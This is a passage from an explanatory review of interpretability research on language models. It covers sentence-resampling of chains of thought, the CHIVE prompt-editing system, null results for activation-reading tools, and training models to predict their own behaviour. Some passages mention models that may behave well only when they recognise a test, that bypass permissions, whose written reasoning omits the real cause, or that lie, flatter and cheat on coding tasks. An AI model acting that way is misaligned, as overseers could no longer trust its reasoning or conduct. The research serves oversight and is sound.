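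Macar and colleagues asked Qwen3-8B whether to interview candidates for an IT job, varying the candidate's name to suggest a different gender or ethnicity. They generated 500 chains of thought for each version of eight résumés, resampled once from every sentence, and grouped similar sentences. The sentence "Therefore, the answer is no" preceded a rejection 99% of the time but had almost no effect on the decision, because the earlier reasoning had already determined it. "But the question is whether he should be interviewed" raised the acceptance rate by up to 7.5 percentage points. Sentences that appeared more often for Black women than for White men tended to favour an interview, although the correlation was modest (r = 0.25).

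### Cheaper scores for the same sentences

Resampling every sentence of a 144-sentence text 100 times requires 14,400 continuations. If each is as long as the text it replaces, they total about 30 million tokens. Macar and colleagues say the main limitation is the computation required, and consider the method better suited to later analysis than to monitoring a model as it runs.

Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, avoid generating new text. Their method, AttriCoT, removes one sentence at a time from the problem or the reasoning and measures how the log probability of each later sentence changes. It then fits a linear formula like ContextCite's, with $v$ again showing whether a sentence is present:

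$$\log P(y_t)\approx \gamma_t+\sum_{s}\alpha_{s,t}\,v_s+\sum_{\tau<t}\beta_{\tau,t}\,v_\tau$$

For sentence $y_t$, $\alpha_{s,t}$ gives the scores of the problem's sentences and $\beta_{\tau,t}$ gives those of the earlier reasoning. The method is a form of occlusion and, like blocking attention, needs one forward pass per sentence.

To compare methods, Wei and colleagues removed up to 20% of the preceding sentences, starting with the highest-scoring, and measured how much the log probability of the later sentence fell. The table shows their results on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Higher numbers are better, and R1 marks models trained on DeepSeek-R1's output.

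| Method | R1 Llama 8B | R1 Qwen 14B | R1 Qwen3 8B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AttriCoT | 231 | 217 | 139 | 167 |
| Sentence masking from *Thought Anchors* | 196 | 182 | 123 | 161 |
| Asking a language model, best version | 136 | 154 | 62 | 72 |
| Changing attention in one layer, better version | 107 | 111 | 66 | 58 |

AttriCoT also did best in nearly all comparisons on four other datasets, although sentence masking came close on logic puzzles. The test somewhat favours AttriCoT, because its scores already measure how removing a sentence changes the log probability. The attention method needs much less compute than the others because it changes weights in one layer and estimates the rest with a small network, but this shortcut made it far less accurate.

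These scores don't replace resampling. AttriCoT measures how much a sentence supports the text the model wrote, whereas resampling measures how the sentence changes what the model goes on to write. For the hexadecimal problem, AttriCoT could show which earlier lines supported the calculation of 419,430, but not that the model would often have answered "20" without sentence 13. Receiver-head scores take even less compute, but they agree only weakly with resampling. Neither Bogdan and colleagues nor Wei and colleagues tested gradient scores on these sentences, so it is unclear whether they would do better.

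An interactive page, *Thought Anchors vs Attention Anchors*, lets users compare resampling scores with scores computed by tracing attention back from the answer. Like attention rollout, this tracing takes little computation, but it averages all heads, including idle ones.

### Later findings in 2026

*Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026) applied the receiver-head method to a 7-billion-parameter version of R1-Distill-Qwen. Many of the highest-scoring sentences again stated plans or reflected on earlier steps. The study identified influential sentences by attention alone, so its findings support the attention result but not the resampling result.

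*Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) extends resampling to 30 problems from each of six mathematics benchmarks, with 50 continuations per step. It compares the measured importance of steps with how important they seem to a judge. To allow for chance, it counts an answer as likely at a step only if the lower end of a 95% confidence interval is above one half, which requires at least 32 of the 50 continuations to reach that answer.

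*When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared when signs of commitment to an answer appear inside a model with when the answer appears in its text. Across nine models and seven benchmarks, the two matched on only 61.9% of steps. A sentence that states an answer may therefore come after the model has in effect chosen it. Resampling can detect this if the sampled answers stop varying before that sentence, but it can't show what happened inside the model.

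*It's the Problem, Not the Path* (2026) questions how valuable the anchors are by testing whether continuing from a point in the reasoning gives better results than starting again with the same total computation. Only 1 of 178 cases showed an anchor with value that a fresh start could not reproduce. This result is consistent with the finding that sentence 13 changed the answer to the hexadecimal problem, but it suggests that a developer who only wants more right answers could often use the computation for new attempts instead of looking for such sentences.

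## CHIVE: explaining behaviour in real conversations by editing prompts

Macar and colleagues planted a misleading hint in each prompt, so they knew which influence to look for. In ordinary use, nobody has planted a cause, so the reason for an odd response is unknown. *Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) introduced CHIVE (Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits), an automated system that finds odd responses to real prompts and edits the prompts to discover the cause. Its explanations are claims about which edits would change a behaviour, not about the model's internal computation.

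### How CHIVE investigates a behaviour

About 91% of the prompts come from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. The rest involve system prompts or tools. Language models do most of the work, in four steps:

1. *Sample.* The model under study, called the target model, writes 30 responses to each prompt.
2. *Screen.* An investigator, usually Claude Opus 4.6, reads the responses and rates how unexpected the behaviour is on a five-point scale. CHIVE continues with prompts that score at least 3, provided the behaviour occurs in at least 30% of responses. The investigator also writes a yes/no question for recognising the behaviour in a single response.
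3. *Investigate.* The investigator runs 5 to 15 experiments. In each one it edits the prompt and collects 30 new responses, and another model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, answers the yes/no question for every response. The share of "yes" answers is the rate of the behaviour.
4. *Verify.* A judge scores from 1 to 10 how well the experiments support the investigator's explanation. For evaluation data, CHIVE averages five such scores and keeps investigations with an average of at least 8.

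The yes/no question stays the same throughout an investigation, so the investigator can't redefine the behaviour to suit its explanation. The judge is a weaker safeguard because it is the same model as the investigator and may miss the same errors.

In the evaluation runs, an investigation cost an average of $1.90 in fees for the investigator model, of which $0.96 was for the experiments, $0.75 for the judge and $0.20 for screening. A version with fewer experiments, 10 responses per experiment and a single judgement cost $0.90. These figures leave out the cost of running the target model, which writes over 300 responses if there are ten experiments.

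### Why Gemma misread a function

In one conversation, a user asked Google's Gemma-3-27B to explain an animation script that contained the function randomNum(max, min). The function computes

$$\lfloor r\times\text{max}\rfloor+\text{min}$$

where $r$ is a random number from 0 up to, but not including, 1, and the brackets round down. With max = 10 and min = 2, the first part ranges from 0 to 9, so the function returns values from 2 to 11. Gemma said 2 to 9. It misstated the range in 26 of 30 responses, often after tracing each step of the arithmetic correctly.

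When the investigator renamed the parameters "a" and "b" and left the rest of the code unchanged, Gemma made the mistake in only 1 of 30 responses. The table shows the error rates for the other names the investigator tried.

| Names of the two parameters | Responses with the error |
|---|---|
| max, min (original) | 87% |
| upper, lower | 57% |
| range, offset | 20% |
| a, min | 17% |
| multiplier, offset | 10% |
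| max, offset | 7% |
| a, b | 3% |

Errors were rare both with "multiplier" and "offset", which describe what the parameters do, and with "a" and "b", which do not. The errors therefore seem to come from names that suggest the limits of a range. Changing either "max" or "min" alone removed most of the errors, so the two names mainly cause errors in combination. Single edits therefore reveal the influence of both names, unlike in the review with "great" and "superb". The smaller differences in the table are weak evidence, since 20% and 10% are six and three responses out of 30.

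Other experiments tested rival explanations. Gemma made the error 93% of the time when given the function without the rest of the script, so the surrounding code was not the cause. The rate fell only to 73% when a comment explained what the parameters do.

The investigator also tested whether Gemma had noticed the odd naming but kept quiet to be helpful. When it asked Gemma to look for bugs, the error rate fell to 43%. CHIVE's report lists this hypothesis as refuted, which seems too strong given that the instruction halved the errors. The instruction may instead have made Gemma check the code more carefully, but the experiment can't distinguish between these explanations. Karvonen and colleagues expect many of CHIVE's explanations to be incomplete or partly wrong, and they use only the measured effects of edits to score other methods.

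A saliency map for one response might also have highlighted "max" and "min", and in much less time, but it would not have shown that "upper" and "lower" cause the same error or that an explanatory comment barely helps.

### Turning experiments into claims

CHIVE takes up to four claims from each investigation. Each claim is that a particular edit changes the rate of the behaviour by at least 30 percentage points. A claim counts as true if the measured change was at least 50 points and false if it was at most 15. CHIVE excludes experiments with results in between, including the request to look for bugs, which changed the rate by 44 points.

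The gap between the thresholds makes the labels less likely to be due to chance. A rate near 50%, measured on 30 responses, has a standard error of about 9 percentage points, and the difference between two such rates has a standard error of about 13 points. A measured change of 50 points is therefore very unlikely to be noise. However, CHIVE can't use an edit that reduces a behaviour's rate from 30% to zero, because that is a change of only 30 points.

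The false claims are hard to dismiss at a glance because each comes from a hypothesis the investigator thought worth testing. A model without access to the results writes the description of each edit, so the wording can't reveal the results.

Karvonen and colleagues then filter the claims. They drop behaviours with only a vague cause, such as the model giving a story's hero a particular name whenever several plot elements occur together. They also drop edits that change several things at once, and edits whose effect doesn't recur when another agent recreates them from their descriptions. For Gemma, 1,408 investigations produced 4,433 claims, and 1,294 remained after filtering and balancing the numbers of true and false claims.

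### Testing three tools that read activations

The claims make it possible to test whether a tool for explaining models improves predictions about edits, which is what counterfactual simulatability measures. A predictor, Claude Opus 4.8, reads the conversation and a claim, and gives the probability that the claim is true. Karvonen and colleagues compared its success with and without tools that read the target model's activations, the vectors it computes internally:

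- *An activation oracle* is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. The predictor chooses a stretch of the conversation and asks a question about it.
- *A natural-language autoencoder* turns the activation at one token into a written description. The predictor can choose up to 32 tokens per call.
- *A sparse autoencoder* breaks an activation down into a few active features with short labels, much like the features in Anthropic's attribution graphs. The predictor again chooses up to 32 tokens and sees the 15 strongest features at each.

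The predictor could make up to five calls for each claim. The main measure was AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen true claim gets a higher score than a randomly chosen false one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The table shows the results for this predictor and two others on the claims about Gemma.

| What the predictor could use | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
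|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| With activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
| With natural-language autoencoder | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
| With sparse autoencoder | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

No tool improved any predictor, and two made Gemini's predictions clearly worse. The GPT and Gemini results also address the concern that Claude models had both produced the claims and made the predictions.

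Karvonen and colleagues tried several ways to make the tools work, but none helped. They varied the number of calls from 2 to 10 and the number of tokens per call from 16 to 64. The change in AUROC stayed between −0.012 and +0.004, and every 95% confidence interval included zero. They also rewrote the instructions by hand and let Claude Fable 5 optimise them overnight. For short conversations, they gave the predictor the autoencoder's description of every token, so that it couldn't miss the useful ones. The tools also failed on Qwen3-8B, a smaller target model, with or without reasoning, and on the unfiltered claims.

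### Why the tools didn't help

The tools did affect the predictor's answers. With the natural-language autoencoder, the predictor reversed its answer on 16% of true claims and 10% of false ones. More than four fifths of these reversals were to "the edit has no effect", so accuracy rose from 74% to 81% on false claims but fell from 73% to 63% on true ones.

Two examples from earlier runs show how the same shift can help or hurt. Gemma had recommended MiniLM for building a chatbot, although that model can't generate text. The claim was that adding a requirement to answer in natural language would change the recommendation. The autoencoder's descriptions contained no sign that Gemma distinguished models that generate text from those that don't. The predictor lowered its probability for the claim from 0.50 to 0.25, correctly, since the edit had no effect.

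In the other example, a user asked about the goals that streamers set on Twitch, and Gemma looked up a channel called "xqc", which the user had not mentioned. The name appeared once in the prompt, as the default value for an unrelated tool. Replacing this default stopped the behaviour, so Gemma had copied the name from there. But the autoencoder's description was about famous streamers, and xqc is one, so the predictor wrongly attributed the lookup to xqc's fame and lowered its probability from 0.56 to 0.32.

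According to Karvonen and colleagues, the tools' outputs nearly always mention the edited part of the prompt and the behaviour, but rarely state that one causes the other. A judge found an explicit causal statement for only 3 of 479 true claims. Applying the autoencoder to every token raised the share from 0.6% to only 1.2%. Weaker hints appeared for 47% of true claims and 30% of false ones, but they added almost nothing to what the predictor could learn from the conversation.

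The same kinds of tools had done well on models trained to hide something. In one Anthropic test, researchers gave an activation oracle the activations at the marker that opens the model's turn and asked it for the model's secret word. A secret word stands out because it appears nowhere in the conversation, but the cause of a natural behaviour is usually in the prompt, as "max" and "min" were. The predictor then needs evidence of whether that part of the prompt affected the behaviour.

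### Saliency maps and interventions

Karvonen and colleagues did not test input saliency maps, so their result gives no direct evidence about those maps. They also excluded tools that intervene, such as activation patching. A claim's label comes from editing the prompt and running the model again, so a predictor that could edit the prompt could obtain the label directly, and one that could change the model's internal states could come close to it.

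Occlusion would break this rule because it edits the input, but a gradient map might not. A gradient map would be a useful addition because it links the prompt to the output, which the three tools rarely did. In the Twitch example, a gradient map for "xqc" might have highlighted the default value, but the predictor had already noticed that value by reading the prompt, so the map might not have added much. The impossibility theorems of Bilodeau and colleagues are another reason to doubt such maps, at least those made with complete methods such as integrated gradients.

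Some effects may be impossible to predict without running the edit, so the restriction to read-only tools also leaves the best possible score unknown. A predictor with an AUROC of 0.81 could be close to that limit or far below it.

### Reactions to the null result

Anthropic, where three of the four researchers work, uses tools of this kind in its system cards, the reports it publishes about new models. Karvonen and colleagues write on the company's alignment blog that their result neither validates nor invalidates this use. System cards mostly deal with behaviour for which nobody has a clean experiment, and often describe what a model seemed to believe. But such a description can imply a counterfactual. If a tool suggests that a model considered it legitimate to bypass a permission, this is reassuring only if the model would not have bypassed it otherwise. The researchers advise treating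 causal claims from these tools as suggestive evidence at most, and would like system cards to separate what a tool revealed from what a reader could see in the conversation.

Samuel Marks, one of the researchers, wrote in a comment on the forum version, *Evaluating Explanations of LLM Behavior In The Wild with Counterfactual Experiments*, that he considered the test fair and trusted the tools less after seeing the result. But he had always expected them to help most where prompt edits are difficult. For example, a model might behave well because it recognises a test, and checking this with prompt edits is difficult because it is hard to write a realistic scenario in which a model could do serious harm. CHIVE's claims favour prompt edits by design, because each claim describes an edit that worked or failed.

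A reader asked whether the tools more often suggested wrong causes or missed the right one. The published examples include both errors, and Karvonen and colleagues don't report which is more common. The reader also suggested that some behaviours may reflect simple patterns in the training data, leaving little internal processing to detect.

Another possible defence is that these tools are for coming up with hypotheses, not for deciding between them. Karvonen and colleagues tested this on four published cases in which a natural-language autoencoder had suggested the cause of a strange behaviour. They described each behaviour to two older Claude models and asked for five guesses at its cause. For every case and model, the published cause was among the first three guesses in at least 6 of 10 attempts. This suggests that good hypotheses are easy to find without the tool. However, the researchers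 knew the causes when they wrote the descriptions, so their wording may have given some clues.

### Causes missing from the written reasoning

CHIVE can also check the reasons a model gives in its chain of thought. With reasoning switched on, Qwen3-8B had to pick two shows from a list of 14 and write a story about them. It chose *Phineas and Ferb* in all 30 responses, and its reasoning mentioned the show's popularity. When the investigator moved the show from the top of the list to the end, Qwen chose it in only 4 of 30 responses, so the show's position affected the choice far more than its popularity did.

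In another case, a user asked for an alternate history in which Woodrow Wilson was the world's first fascist dictator. Qwen portrayed Wilson as peace-seeking in 29 of 30 responses, and in 27 of them its reasoning didn't discuss how to portray him. Replacing his name with an invented one reduced the peace-seeking portrayals to 3 of 30, so Qwen's knowledge of the real Wilson had overridden the request. Resampling sentences of the reasoning, as Bogdan and colleagues do, probably wouldn't reveal this influence, because no sentence states it.

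### Training models to predict the effects of edits

Karvonen and colleagues also used CHIVE's claims as training data. After a model had responded to a prompt, they showed it a claim about its own behaviour and trained it to answer "Yes" or "No". They trained Qwen3-8B on 36,824 claims from investigations by Opus, and the much larger Qwen3.5-397B on 40,368 claims from its own investigations of itself. Any improvement in the larger model therefore couldn't come from copying a stronger one.

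The first test used planted hints, which were not part of the training. In one version, the user gives an opinion on whether the writer of a Reddit post behaved badly. In the other, a multiple-choice question comes with a cue such as a professor's supposed answer. The model has given the answer that the hint suggests, and must say whether it would have answered differently without the hint. In half of the 300 cases for each model and type of hint, the hint changed the answer, so always giving the same reply would be 50% accurate. The accuracies below are calculated from the published rates of correct and false "Yes" replies.

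| Model and type of hint | Before training | After training | Opus 4.8 reading the same text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, user's opinion | 50% | 87% | 78% |
| Qwen3-8B, multiple choice | 50% | 65% | 83% |
| Qwen3.5-397B, user's opinion | 50% | 56% | 65% |
| Qwen3.5-397B, multiple choice | 59% | 72% | 80% |

Training improved performance in every row, but by widely varying amounts. Before training, Qwen3-8B output "Yes" almost every time. The larger model rarely output "Yes" before or after training, so its accuracy understates how well it ranks the cases. Opus had an advantage on the multiple-choice questions because a capable model can identify correct answers, which were less likely to depend on the hint.

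The trained models also improved on claims from new investigations, some using WildChat prompts and others from PETRI, a program that leads models through risky scenarios. On every set, the trained models came within 0.03 AUROC of Opus when it was given the same conversations. They did slightly better than Opus on the unfiltered claims, mostly where the cause was vague.

This breadth matters because methods that work on hints may not work on other influences. Karvonen and colleagues cite a method for making written reasoning more faithful that gained 35 percentage points with planted hints but only 2 on ordinary benchmark questions. Still, a model that answers yes or no about one proposed edit has limited practical use because anyone with access to it can run the edit.

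### Asking for an explanation instead

A model that could name the cause of its behaviour would be more useful, because the user wouldn't have to suspect the cause first. Karvonen and colleagues therefore trained the same models on CHIVE's written reports, but the results were weaker.

In the hint test, an explanation counted as correct if it gave the hint as the cause when, and only when, the hint had made the difference. The larger model improved from 59% to 68%, while Qwen3-8B didn't improve. Opus scored 64%. It blamed the user's opinion in every case where the hint was that opinion, so half of its explanations for those cases were wrong.

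The researchers also gave the explanations to other models and asked them to predict the effects of edits. Before training, the explanations made no difference. After training, they helped weak predictors but misled strong ones, because they confidently named specific edits and were often wrong. Explanations in the style of a CHIVE report can therefore be more plausible without being more faithful.

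### Does a model have special knowledge of itself?

A model trained on its own behaviour might draw on internal information that no outsider has, or it might just learn how it usually behaves. To find out, Karvonen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B on the same claims about Qwen, then repeated this with claims about Llama. Each model predicted the other as well as the other predicted itself, so they found no sign of special access. They note that an earlier study, which used the same two models and planted hints, had found that models predicted themselves better. One possible reason for the difference is that this advantage takes more training data to appear when behaviour is varied.

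*Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) describes a version of Qwen3.6-27B with an added "observer" role, which answers questions about what the model did or would do. Part of the training used CHIVE's method. The observer estimated how likely a behaviour was after an edit, and its reward depended on the squared difference between this estimate and the measured rate. For example, if the observer estimated 0.2 for a behaviour that occurred in 1 of 30 responses, the difference would be about 0.17 and the squared difference about 0.03.

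The tests covered behaviours such as lying, flattery and cheating on coding tasks, and did not ask about edits. The observer's average AUROC was 0.907, compared with 0.828 for an outside model reading the conversations and 0.796 for an activation oracle. Two larger models trained on the same data reached 0.684 and 0.647, which the paper cites as evidence that sharing the model's weights helps.

The comparison is not entirely clear, because both of these larger models did worse than the outside model without such training. The training may have suited them badly for reasons unrelated to access. The observer also got its best score when answering immediately. When it reasoned first, the training that included CHIVE's edits raised its AUROC from 0.719 to 0.823, about the same as an outside model that reasoned over the conversation (0.822).
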